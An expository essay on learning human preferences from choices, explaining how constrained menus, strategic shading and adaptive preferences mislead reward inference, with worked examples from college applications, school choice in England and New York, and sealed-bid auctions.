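# Learning human values from choices distorted by competition and constrained options

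## What a choice can and cannot show about a person's wants

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, rankings, ratings or demonstrations, so that a machine can act on it. Engineers use it to train chatbots, recommender systems and robots, because people find it much easier to pick between options than to spell out what they want in a form a machine can use. The idea comes from economists, who have long treated choices as evidence of preferences. The quality of that evidence depends on the conditions of the choice. People choose from the options they have, often in competition with others, and their circumstances have helped shape what they want.

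Take a student with excellent grades whose family has little money. She could apply to an elite college, and she applies to the local one. Someone who sees only the application can explain it in at least four ways:

- She prefers the local college, perhaps because it is near her family or teaches what she wants to study.
- The elite college was closed to her, or she did not know that it was an option.
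- She wanted the elite college but expected to lose the place to other applicants, so she applied where she would get in.
- She used to want the elite college and stopped wanting it because it seemed out of reach.

An AI adviser that takes the application at face value will recommend more colleges like the local one. Those recommendations serve her well if the first explanation is correct, but they steer her away from what she wants if the third is correct, and quite possibly if the second is. The fourth is harder to judge because she would now agree with the recommendations.

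Many real students face this choice. *The Missing "One-Offs"* (Hoxby and Avery, 2012) found that many high-achieving American students from low-income families are unlikely to meet a teacher or an older schoolmate who attended a selective college. *Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) changed the conditions of the choice for about 2,000 such students a year, in 2015 and 2016, across some 500 Michigan high schools. In a random half of the schools, the students received a mailing that encouraged them to apply to the University of Michigan, the state's most selective college, and guaranteed four years free of tuition and fees if they were admitted. The guarantee added almost nothing to the aid these students would have received anyway, but it came before they applied instead of after they were admitted. Compared with the other schools, the mailing raised the share of students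 who applied to the university from 26 to 68 percent, and the share who enrolled at highly selective colleges from 12 to 27 percent.

For roughly 42 students in every hundred, then, failing to apply was no settled verdict against the university.

### Preference, utility and revealed preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks X above Y. Under this definition, a preference differs from the act of choosing. In modern theory the ranking is basic, and a utility function represents it by giving higher numbers to the options the person ranks higher. The choice set, or menu, consists of the options the person knew of and could have taken when choosing.

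Revealed preference works in the other direction, inferring the ranking from the choice. In its simplest form, X is at least as good as Y for a person if and only if she chooses X from some set that also contains Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences entirely by choices, without reference to mental states, but most economists did not follow him. In the student's case, the requirement that the set also contain Y matters most. If the elite college was not in her choice set, her application shows how she ranks the local college against the other options in the set, but not against the elite college.

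Economists can test whether a person's choices are consistent. The weak axiom of revealed preference, for example, rules out choosing X over Y from one menu and Y over X from another. But consistent choices can still mislead us about what the person wants. A student who no longer wants to attend an elite college will never apply to one, and neither will a student who still wants to but always expects a rejection.

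Philosophers disagree about whether preferences are mental states or only patterns of choice. Those who think they are mental states point out that most choices also depend on beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of higher education, where a student's choice depends on what she thinks each course will lead to. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues that the theory survives this objection, but allows a limited appeal to mental states when economists describe the options a person is choosing between. On either view, an observer has to know something about what the student took her options to be.

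### The noisy-choice model

People sometimes pick the option they rank lower, so AI researchers seldom use revealed preference in its strict form. They assume instead that better options are chosen more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the usual formula, which in the terms used here is

P(c) = exp(β · U(c)) / Σ exp(β · U(c′))

where c is the option chosen, U is utility, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The constant β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows without limit, she becomes certain to take the best. Suppose the elite college has a utility of 2 for the student and the local one a utility of 1. With β = 1 she picks the elite college 73 percent of the time, and with β = 3 she does so 95 percent of the time.

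The exponential form is less arbitrary than it looks. Suppose a person perceives the utility of each option with a random error, then takes whichever option looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, her choices obey the formula exactly. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, present this derivation for pairs of options. (Elsewhere in their tutorial beta divides the utility, so a large value there means a less reliable chooser.)

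To learn from choices, a machine uses the formula in reverse to find the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. The Michigan experiment shows how this can go wrong. With applying and not applying as the two options and β set to 1, the machine infers from the 26 percent who applied without the mailing that applying has a utility 1.05 lower than not applying. From the 68 percent who applied with the mailing, it infers a utility 0.75 higher. The inferred preference changes sign, although the aid available was practically the same in both groups. Changing β does not fix this, because β describes random error, and whatever held these students back consistently made them less likely to apply. Lowering β makes both gaps larger and raising it makes them smaller, but no positive value reverses either one.

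More generally, choices alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how she goes about getting it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues her preferences and a person who has the opposite preferences and systematically acts against them. Favouring the simpler explanation does not separate the two. Any inference from choices to wants therefore needs assumptions from outside the data, such as those of the noisy-choice model.

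Some of its assumptions are false even when the observer knows the menu. Under the formula, adding an option can only lower the share of people who choose each existing option. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, illustrate the failure with two sightseeing trips, one to Paris and one to London, that both include free coffee. At first, 70 percent of people might choose Paris and 30 percent London. Adding a London trip without coffee, which is plainly worse than the one with it, may raise the share choosing London with coffee to 40 percent. Psychologists have observed such effects in many kinds of choice. A model that allows for them predicted human choices better than the standard formula on all four data sets that De Peuter and colleagues tried.

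### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

In AI training, utility is usually called "reward", and reward learning means estimating it from human behaviour. Some of that behaviour comes from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task and the machine records it. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from an implicit set of everything the person could have done. If someone steers a robot around a rug, the set also includes all the routes across it. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that makes the demonstrated route probable compared with the others. The sum in the formula includes routes that nobody took, so the result depends on which routes the learner's set includes. Jeon and colleagues warn that this set may be wrong, and Zeng and colleagues name complete knowledge of the menu as a limiting assumption of the method.

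The other main source, and the usual one for chatbots, is pairwise comparison. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Developers fit a reward model to many of these judgements, then train the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such data identify only differences between rewards, since adding the same amount to every reward leaves the fit unchanged. Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations because both options are on the screen and the annotator competes with nobody for the better answer. Most choices people make in their own lives meet neither condition.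 Even with both options visible, Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*, a course lecture on preference data, annotators' preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed.

### Markets in which the other side must accept

Price rations ordinary goods. If more people want a good than there are units to sell, its price rises until enough of them drop out. Someone who drops out either values the good at less than its price or cannot afford it.

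College places are allocated differently, through a matching market. In such a market, price alone does not decide who gets what, because the other side must also accept the person who wants it. Schools, jobs and partners are the standard examples. A selective college charges a fee at which more people want to come than it can take, and then chooses among them. An applicant who is willing to pay may still be rejected, so a sensible applicant has to think about her rivals and how the college will judge her.

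In Michigan, the most selective college was also the cheapest four-year college for the poorest students. Dynarski and colleagues report that a student whose family earned less than $30,000 faced an average net cost of $3,249 a year at the University of Michigan, compared with $7,058 at Michigan State University and $12,316 at Eastern Michigan University. Admission to the University of Michigan was still scarce. *Degrees of Mobility* (Burland, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the experiment, reports that the university admitted 46 percent of the applicants who met the study's criteria and 29 percent of applicants overall. The guarantee of free tuition gave no advantage in admission.

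Such odds can lead the student to apply to the college she wants less. Suppose she can send only one application, and the elite college is worth 2 to her, the local college 1, and no college 0. The local college takes everyone who applies, and she has a 46 percent chance at the elite one. Applying to the elite college is worth 0.46 × 2 = 0.92 on average, less than the certain 1 from the local college, so she is right to apply to the local one. An observer who applies the noisy-choice formula as if she could have either college will wrongly conclude that she prefers the local one. If her chance at the elite college rose above 50 percent, she would apply there instead, even though her preferences had not changed.

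### Three distortions

In this simplified picture, a person has a want, a menu of possible acts, and expectations about how other people will respond. She chooses the act that best serves the want, given those expectations. Her choice can mislead an observer about her want, her menu, or her expectations.

*Constraint* alters the menu. The better option was missing, or the person did not know it was there.

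In *strategic shading*, a person reports or pursues something other than what she most wants because of what she expects others to do. Those expectations change which act best serves her want, while the want itself and her options stay the same.

*Adaptation* alters the want itself. The result is an adaptive preference, one that a person has because the alternatives were, or seemed, unavailable.

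We can see the difference by asking what the student would do if the elite college offered her a place she could afford.

| Explanation | What it alters | What she wants now | Her response to an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain preference | Nothing | The local college | Declines |
| Constraint | The menu | Her application does not show it | Accepts if she wants the elite college |
| Strategic shading | The best act given the want | The elite college | Accepts |
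| Adaptation | The want | The local college | Declines |

An offer would expose strategic shading and supply the information that constraint had hidden. It would not distinguish an adapted want from one the student had all along, since she would decline in both cases. To separate those, an observer would need to know what she wanted earlier, or what she comes to want after living with wider options for a while.

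The categories overlap. A college that is certain to reject her is not a real option, even if she can apply, so strategic shading becomes constraint as her chance of acceptance falls to zero. A constraint that lasts for years can also produce adaptation.

The mailing in Michigan probably acted on more than one of these at once. It made an uncertain price certain, which changed the options the students thought they had. It also told them that they were strong candidates, which may have raised their estimate of their chances, and a personal invitation could well revive a want that a student had given up. Dynarski and colleagues favour explanations from behavioural economics, namely uncertainty about cost, too much weight on immediate costs, and an excessive fear of losses. The last two are errors in choosing, which can also make people's choices differ from their wants. The jump from 26 to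 68 percent is good evidence that the original choices were a poor guide to what the students wanted under clear terms, but it does not show how much each cause contributed.

### What serving revealed preferences assumes

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a view they consider dominant in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. On this view, a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can, and it can infer those preferences more or less directly from the person's choices.

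The view is attractive because choices are observable and people usually know their own circumstances better than an outsider does. A system that sets aside people's choices in favour of a judgement about what they should want treats them like children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about theories of welfare that count only some preferences, which is that paternalism is hard to avoid when someone other than the person decides which ones count.

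Inferring a person's wants from her choices still requires that all three distortions be absent or that the observer be able to correct for them. The observer's list of options must match the options the person had. The person must have pursued what she most wanted rather than the best she could expect to get. Finally, her wants must not have adapted to her circumstances, or the adaptation must not matter.

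Constraint and strategic shading raise questions of fact, which records of who could have gone where, or who accepted which offer, can help answer. Adaptation also raises a question of value. Even if a researcher proved that the student stopped wanting the elite college because it seemed out of reach, her adviser would still have to judge how much her present want should count in deciding what to do for her.

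## Choices made from a shorter list of options than the observer assumes

An option can be missing from a person's choice set because it is closed to her, she cannot afford it, or she never noticed it. An observer who assumes she could have taken it misreads her choice in the same way in all three cases. The cases differ in what evidence would reveal the mistake and what help would widen her options.

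A barred option is one the chooser could not obtain whatever she did, such as a school that admits only children who live nearby. Anyone who knows the admission rules can rule that school out. Records of prices and incomes help identify unaffordable options, but the boundary is blurred. A family that could pay for a private school only by selling its home does have the option in a sense, and turning it down shows that the family values the school less than the home. An unnoticed option is open and affordable, but the chooser does not know of it or think of it. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* that some choice sets, such as the colleges that admitted a student, are missing from the data only because nobody recorded them. Others, such as the computers a shopper knew about, exist only in the chooser's mind.

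A barred option becomes available when the rules change, an unaffordable one when the person has more money, and an unnoticed one when the person learns about it. In practice, these categories overlap. For example, when schools admit students by distance, a family with money can move closer, so the rule excludes only families who cannot afford to move.

### Choice set misspecification

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, introduced the problem to alignment research and named it. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also has a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and she does not notice it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

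The robot needs a list of the person's options to apply the noisy-choice formula. If the person does something that is not on the list, the error is obvious and the robot can fall back on safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore study errors that the person's choice does not reveal. They sort these errors by how the robot's list overlaps with the list of options the person actually had, and by whether the person had access to the best option on either list.

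| Class | Best option | Robot's list, compared with the person's | Effect on the robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | On both lists | Omits some options | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | On both lists | Adds some options | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | On both lists | Omits some and adds others | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | On the robot's list only | Adds some options | Too low | 0.228 |
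| B3 | On the robot's list only | Omits some and adds others | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a robot's list that only omits options cannot contain one that the person lacked.

The numbers come from simulations in four gridworlds, simple maps of 20 by 20 squares. A route starts in the top left corner and ends at a goal in the bottom right, or after 35 steps. Some squares contain lava. The reward for a route depends on how much lava it crosses, how long it takes and whether it reaches the goal. The robot initially knows the value of the goal but not how much weight the person gives to lava or time. A simulated person demonstrates the best route on her list of options, and the robot updates its beliefs twice, once with her true list and once with a wrong one. Freedman and colleagues compared the entropy of the two beliefs, which measures how spread out they are,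 to see whether the wrong list made the robot too confident. Regret is the reward lost, by the person's true standards, when the robot plans using the beliefs it formed from the wrong list instead of the true one. It can be negative, because a wrong list sometimes happens to move the robot's beliefs closer to the truth.

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often left the robot's performance unchanged. The means differ because of rarer, larger failures. Mean regret in class B3 was nine times that in B2, and the worst single case reached 24.7. The B3 mean is a rough figure because each class had only 24 trials.

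Suppose the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. In class B2, the robot's list contains both routes and some better ones. The route she rejected is still evidence that she dislikes lava, although the robot may wrongly infer that she likes long journeys. In class B3, the list can leave out the route she rejected. Her choice may then be the longest route on the list and the one with the most lava, so the robot infers that she wants as long a journey and as much lava as possible. The same could happen with schools. A family that can get into two schools, with pass rates of 30 and 40 percent, picks the one with 40 percent. An observer who has never heard of the other school, and who assumes the family could also have chosen schools with pass rates of 60 and 80 percent, will conclude that it prefers low pass rates.

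Freedman and colleagues prove that the regrets in classes A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign. Their proof uses two lists, X and Y, from which the person would choose the same route. If she has X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is the return from learning with X minus the return from learning with Y. Swapping the lists leaves her route the same but changes the sign of the regret, so the average regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

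The theorem gives little reassurance in practice because it assumes that errors are symmetrical, and real errors need not be. An observer who assumes that everybody can apply everywhere, for example, always errs towards a list that is too long. The proof also requires that the person would choose the same option from either list, which is false when the option missing from her list is the one she would have taken.

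Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of long lists, which make A2 more likely and B3 less so. Long lists protect well against learning the opposite of the truth, but they do not help the student who could not have attended the elite college, because her case is B2, where the longer list is the error. Most of the simulations also drew their lists at random. In one further gridworld, the person had a more realistic limitation and considered only routes that end at the goal. The robot's list included one extra route, which avoided the lava altogether but never reached the goal, and this addition produced a regret of 0.67.

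### Overlooked differences between visible options

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) address a related problem in AI, that several reward functions may fit the same feedback equally well. Their method keeps all of them and chooses the course of action whose worst result across them is best. In the peanut example, a robot using this method could protect the shopper only if its designers had included "did not see the other pack" as a possible explanation alongside "likes flashy packaging".

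People can also miss things when every option is in front of them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models an annotator who compares two chatbot answers with limited time and attention. In the usual model, the log odds of choosing one answer equal the difference in reward. Xing writes them instead as

log odds = η + β · Δ

where Δ is the difference the annotator would find after careful thought, β measures how much attention that particular comparison gets, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. An even split of votes may then mean that the answers are equally good, or that one is much better for a reason few people notice. The standard model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

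Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority of annotators is right about each pair. Suppose answer A is the best and C the worst, but A's advantages are subtle. A beats B in 55 percent of votes and beats C in 55 percent, while B beats C in 80 percent because the difference is obvious. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by total wins. B wins 62.5 percent of its comparisons and A only 55 percent, so the model ranks B first.

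More votes of the same kind do not help, because many combinations of reward, attention and default produce the same percentages. Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models, and found patterns that a single score per model cannot explain, even allowing for chance. Uneven attention would produce such patterns, but so could differences in voters' tastes.

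As one remedy, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes that a robot use statistical patterns in a person's teaching to detect which features the teaching left unspecified, and then draw her attention to those features when it asks her to compare options.

### Why repeated choices may not help

A small calculation shows when more data fails to resolve uncertainty about which options a person had. An observer initially considers two hypotheses about the person, "prefers A" and "prefers B", equally likely. The preferred option has a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0, β is 2, and the person chooses A.

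If both options were available, someone who prefers A would choose it with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88, and someone who prefers B would choose it with probability 0.12. Belief in "prefers A" rises to 0.88. If only A was available, everybody would choose it, and belief stays at 0.50. If B was available with probability 0.3, the two likelihoods are

- prefers A: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.964
- prefers B: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.736

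and belief rises only to 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.736) = 0.57.

Now suppose the person chooses A ten times in a row. The result depends on whether B's availability varies from one occasion to the next.

| Availability of B | Belief in "prefers A" after one choice | After ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Always available | 0.88 | Above 0.99 |
| Never available | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Available with probability 0.3, independently each time | 0.57 | 0.94 |
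| Available all ten times with probability 0.3, otherwise never | 0.57 | 0.53 |

In the last row, belief in "prefers A" falls as the observer sees more choices of A. Someone who prefers A would still sometimes pick B if it were available, and the chance that she would choose A ten times out of ten is only 0.88¹⁰, or about 28 percent. An unbroken run of A therefore suggests that B was never available. The observer's belief that B was available drops from 0.30 to about 0.06, and without B the run is no evidence of preference. If she instead chose A nine times and B once, that would prove B had been available throughout, and belief in "prefers A" would rise almost to certainty.

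Many real constraints resemble the last row. A family's address and income change slowly, and a person who has never heard of an option will keep not choosing it. The observer lacks information about which options were available. An observer who wrongly assumes that B always was becomes more certain with each repeated choice, with no better grounds than before.

### Estimating preferences when the menu is unknown

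Economists meet the same problem in data on shopping, travel and insurance. Their consideration-set models treat the menu as something to estimate along with preferences. In its simplest form, such a model is

P(c) = Σ F(G) · P(c | G)

where the sum runs over every possible menu G, F(G) is the share of people who choose from that menu, and P(c | G) is the share of those people who pick option c. The calculation above is a small case, with two menus and F known.

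Usually F is unknown, and researchers observe only the left side of the equation. Suppose 60 percent of people choose A over B. Everyone may have considered both options, with 60 percent preferring A. Or 20 percent may have known only of A, while the rest considered both and split evenly, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of methods for data that cannot settle a question completely, calls learning preferences in this situation "a formidable task". It concludes that researchers need either assumptions about how people choose and form their menus, or richer data.

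The most direct solution is to record the menu, for instance by asking people which options they knew of. Another is to find something that changes the menu without changing tastes. If a leaflet tells a random half of the people about both A and B, the share of them choosing A should stay at 60 percent under the first explanation and fall to 50 percent under the second. Economists often pair this with a variable that changes how attractive an option is without affecting who considers it, and call the pair a two-way exclusion restriction. They may also assume that menus are unrelated to tastes after accounting for observed characteristics, but this is often doubtful because people look harder for the things they want.

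The structure of a problem sometimes makes preferences easier to recover. In insurance, a single number, aversion to risk, may describe a person's taste, so that her ranking of any two policies switches at only one value of that number. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, a 2019 paper, shows that with this property and suitable independent variation in the data, researchers can recover the distribution of preferences under almost any process that determines which policies people consider, including one that depends on their preferences.

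Barseghyan and colleagues assume much less, only that each person's menu has some minimum size, and accept a less precise answer. If there are five policies and every household considered at least three, then at most two were missing from a household's menu, and the one it chose must be among its best three. Applying this reasoning to many households gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate. With a minimum size of one, the method reveals nothing about preferences because the chosen policy may have been the only one considered, which is also why belief stayed at 0.50 when only A was available.

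Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to car insurance, where households choose a deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. Some earlier studies had found an aversion to risk so strong that economists doubted it. Barseghyan and colleagues could explain the choices with low aversion to risk, provided that households chose from different menus. For the model to account for the choices, more than three in four households must have left out some of the available deductibles. A household without savings may rule out a high deductible because it could not pay the bill after an accident, and it then looks more averse to risk than it is. The result depends on the standard theory of choice under risk. Economists who reject that theory explain the same kind of choices by how people weigh risks.

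### Geography and school quality in England

School choice provides some of the best evidence on how much people's apparent preferences reflect the options available to them. Poorer families tend to choose schools with lower test scores, which could mean that they care less about academic results or that they have fewer good schools to choose from.

Burgess, Greaves and colleagues (2015), in *What Parents Want*, distinguished the schools near a family from the schools it could expect to get into, using data on English families who applied to primary schools in 2004. Popular schools in England usually give priority to children who live close by. For each school, the researchers found the distance within which 80 percent of the previous year's intake lived. A family within that distance could feel almost certain of a place. Just over half the families had 13 or more schools within about three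 kilometres, but half had no more than four that they were almost sure to get into.

The researchers then compared families who had the same set of such schools. Across all 5,544 families in this comparison, the poorest fifth chose schools whose test scores were 1.02 standard deviations below those chosen by the richest fifth. Between families with identical sets, the gap was 0.46 standard deviations. Averaged over the four poorer groups, differences in available schools accounted for 68 percent of the gap and differences in preferences for 32 percent. When the researchers estimated preferences as if families could attend any school within three kilometres, rich and poor families appeared to differ more in how much they valued academic standards.

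The 68 percent depends on treating a family's address as given. Richer parents can buy a house near a good school, so some of what the calculation counts as constraint may reflect a preference for good schools that these parents had the money to act on. But the pattern was almost the same among families who had not moved since the child's birth, which suggests that recent moves do not explain the result. The 32 percent is a remainder, so it may include differences in what parents knew as well as in what they wanted. Burgess and colleagues think differences in knowledge matter less in England, where the press has reported primary school results since 1996.

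Tastes do differ between groups even when access is equal. The literature survey *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) cites an estimate that different preferences account for 40 percent of ethnic segregation and 25 percent of income segregation between secondary schools in Amsterdam.

### What families know about schools

Parents in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a North Carolina school district, could apply to schools outside their neighbourhood. The district sent them a guide of about 100 pages in which schools described their own strengths, without test scores. *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement* (Hastings and Weinstein, 2007) studied what happened when parents received the scores.

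In 2004 a federal law required the district to send parents at certain low-performing schools a new application form and results for every school. The share who chose a different school rose from 11 to 16 percent. On average, these parents chose schools that scored half a student-level standard deviation higher than the schools they had chosen a few months earlier. The notice may also have alarmed them about their present school, so the scores alone might not explain the change. So in 2006 Hastings and Weinstein ran an experiment that gave families at randomly selected schools a one-page list of the schools open to them, ranked by results. Among families who had not already received the federal notice, the list raised the share choosing a school other than the guaranteed one by 6.6 percentage points.

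Hastings and Weinstein also report an estimate of the weight parents gave to test scores. The list doubled that weight and effectively erased the difference between richer and poorer families. Someone who saw only the original applications would have concluded that poorer parents cared less about scores. Most parents did not change their choice, though. Those with high-scoring schools nearby were more likely to choose one, since the list is of little use to families who cannot reach a good school.

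These parents had the schools' names but no convenient way to compare them. Other families do not know that a school exists. New York City has more than 400 high schools. In *Overcoming Racial Gaps in School Preferences*, Idoux and Corradini (2024) surveyed about 3,000 parents and guardians there shortly after they had applied. Each saw ten schools, most of them popular and fairly close to home, and recognised about a third. Black and Hispanic families were 7 percent less likely than white and Asian families to recognise the schools that do most to raise test scores, after adjusting for where they lived and how well their children did at school. They were 26 percent more likely to recognise schools with mostly Black and Hispanic students.

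All groups gave similar answers when asked what they wanted in a school, ranking safety, academic progress and graduation rates near the top. The survey also asked about invented schools, which let the researchers vary one feature at a time. A high academic rating raised the stated likelihood of applying by 1.3 points on a six-point scale among Black and Hispanic respondents and by 1.4 points among the others. But when given clear information about results, white and Asian respondents still preferred schools with more white and Asian students, while Black and Hispanic respondents showed no clear preference about racial make-up.

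The survey has two weaknesses as a measure of which schools families were choosing among. Only 15 percent of those invited answered most of it, and they were better off than applicants in general. The survey also took place after families had applied, when they had presumably learned most about the schools that interested them, so differences in taste could explain some of the difference in awareness.

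Idoux and Corradini get better evidence of cause and effect by using the lotteries that help assign children to middle schools. Black and Hispanic students who attended a mostly white and Asian middle school later applied to more effective high schools, which closed 36 percent of the overall gap in the effectiveness of the schools they chose. Their families knew of more high schools, but exposure to their classmates also seems to have weakened the preference for schools with others of their own race. The change of school therefore affected both the options families knew about and their preferences, and the applications alone cannot show how much each contributed.

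Better information about schools also changes other families' choices. Corradini (2024) simulated different ways of publishing school quality in New York. Perfect information led more high-achieving students to compete for the same places, so lower-achieving students' test scores rose more with broad ratings that covered only good or oversubscribed schools.

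## Strategic shading: acting on what can be got

Strategic shading depends on what a person expects others to do. She is shading if she would act differently were her beliefs about other people to change while her wants and options stayed the same. The student with a 46 percent chance at the elite college meets this test, because she would have applied there if her odds had been slightly better.

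Constraint differs from strategic shading. Someone who cannot afford an option, or has never heard of it, will not take it no matter what she believes about her rivals. A bidder who shades her bid could have submitted a higher one, and the auctioneer would have accepted it.

Shading also differs from lying out of mischief, which a person would do even if it changed nothing about what she got. A person who shades departs from the truth only as far as it helps her, so the size of the departure depends on what she wants, and an observer can sometimes use it to infer what that is. Shading need not deceive anyone, either. Families who leave a favourite school off an application, and people who do not approach the partner they like best, may be shading without saying anything false. Auctions are the clearest example of shading because a bid is a single number.

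### Bidding in a sealed auction

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid in private, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. Suppose n bidders each value the good at somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and independent of the other bidders' values. Each bidder knows her own value but not her rivals'. If she bids her full value, she gains nothing by winning, because she pays what the good is worth to her. A lower bid increases her gain if she wins but makes winning less likely.

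Take a bidder with value v, and suppose that every rival bids the same fraction k of his own value. Her bid b beats a given rival if his value is below b/k, which has probability b/k. It beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (b/k)ⁿ⁻¹, so her expected gain is

(v − b) · (b/k)ⁿ⁻¹

This is largest when (n − 1)(v − b) = b, which gives

b = v · (n − 1)/n

The fraction k cancels out. If everyone bids (n − 1)/n of their value, nobody can do better by changing only their own bid. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

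A person who values the good at 0.8 therefore bids 0.40 against one rival and 0.64 against four. With one rival, a bid of 0.40 wins 80 percent of the time and gains 0.40 per win, for an average of 0.32. Bids of 0.30 and 0.50 would each bring an average of 0.30. The same reasoning applies to other distributions of values. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026), a comparison of auction formats, derives the general rule that a bidder offers what she expects the highest rival value to be, given that it is below her own. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) shows that bidding one's full value is generally not the best reply even when everyone else does so. In the uniform case with one rival who bids full value, the best bid for this person is still 0.40.

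A learner that treats her bid as a measure of how much she wants the good will conclude that she wants it 60 percent more when she has four rivals than when she has one. It can also rank people wrongly. Someone who values the good at 0.6 and faces four rivals bids 0.48, while someone who values it at 0.8 and faces one rival bids 0.40. Watching more auctions of the same kind will not correct the mistake, because both people will keep bidding the same way.

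How much a bidder shades her bid depends on the auction's rules as well as her rivals. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays, so she does best to bid exactly her value, whatever the others do. The same person, valuing the item just as much, would bid 0.80 under these rules.

### Recovering values from bids

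*Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) showed that a researcher can recover the distribution of bidders' values from their bids and the number of bidders, without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. *Structural Models of Auctions*, a textbook chapter, sets out the derivation.

Let G(b) be the share of all bids that are at or below b, and let g(b) be the density of bids at b, a measure of how many bids fall close to it. A bidder who offers b beats each rival with probability G(b), so she chooses b to maximise

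(v − b) · G(b)ⁿ⁻¹

Raising her bid slightly makes her more likely to win but reduces what she gains if she does. At the best bid the two effects balance:

(v − b) · (n − 1) · G(b)ⁿ⁻² · g(b) = G(b)ⁿ⁻¹

Solving for v gives

v = b + G(b) / [(n − 1) · g(b)]

Only the bidder knows v, but the researcher can estimate everything on the right side of the formula from the bids alone. In the two-bidder example, bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so G(0.40) is 0.8 and g is 2, and the formula gives 0.40 + 0.8/2 = 0.80. With five bidders, bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, so G(0.64) is 0.8 and g is 1.25, and the formula gives the same value, 0.64 + 0.8/(4 × 1.25) = 0.80.

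The method works because how far a person shades her bid depends on how her rivals bid, and the researcher has their bids. If she judged her rivals correctly, the researcher doesn't have to ask her what she expected. But the researcher must know the number of bidders. A bid of 0.40 comes from a value of 0.80 if there was one rival and from a value of 0.50 if there were four.

To apply the formula, researchers estimate G and g from the recorded bids, then convert each bid into an estimated value. The textbook chapter tests this on 4,000 simulated auctions with five bidders each. The median estimated value was 0.499, compared with a true median of 0.502, and the estimated 90th percentile was 0.887, compared with a true 0.883. The estimates are less reliable for the lowest and highest bids, where the density is hard to measure, so the test leaves out the top and bottom 2 percent.

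A researcher who knows the bidders' values can predict what would happen under rules that nobody has tried. Bids alone are not enough for this, because people bid differently when the rules change.

### What the inversion assumes

*Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auction Models* (2014) and the textbook chapter between them name most of the conditions behind the formula:

- Each bidder knows what the good is worth to her, and her value carries no information about anyone else's.
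- Bidders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.
- Bidders draw their values from the same distribution and follow the same strategy, in which a higher value always leads to a higher bid.
- They play the equilibrium, so their expectations about rival bids are correct, and they do not collude.
- The seller's minimum price is low enough to exclude nobody.
- The researcher knows how many people bid and pools only auctions for comparable goods.

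Some of these matter a great deal. Suppose bidders dislike risk, and each one's utility is the square root of her gain. With one rival, the person who values the good at 0.8 now bids 0.53, because she gives up some profit for a better chance of winning. The formula, which assumes she is neutral about risk, doubles her bid and puts her value at 1.07, above the highest value anyone has. To tell whether a high bid reflects dislike of risk or a high value, researchers need data in which the competition changes but the values don't, such as auctions of similar goods with different numbers of bidders.

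Values are harder to infer from bids when the good is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much, as with the oil under a plot of land. The winner is then likely to be the bidder who overestimated the value most, and sensible bidders lower their bids to correct for this. The same bids could also come from bidders who each have a private value. Here too, variation in the number of bidders helps distinguish the two cases, because the correction for overestimation grows as rivals join.

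Other conditions are easier to relax. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) shows that if values are private and independent, bids determine each bidder's distribution of values even if the researcher does not know what the bidders had learned about one another.

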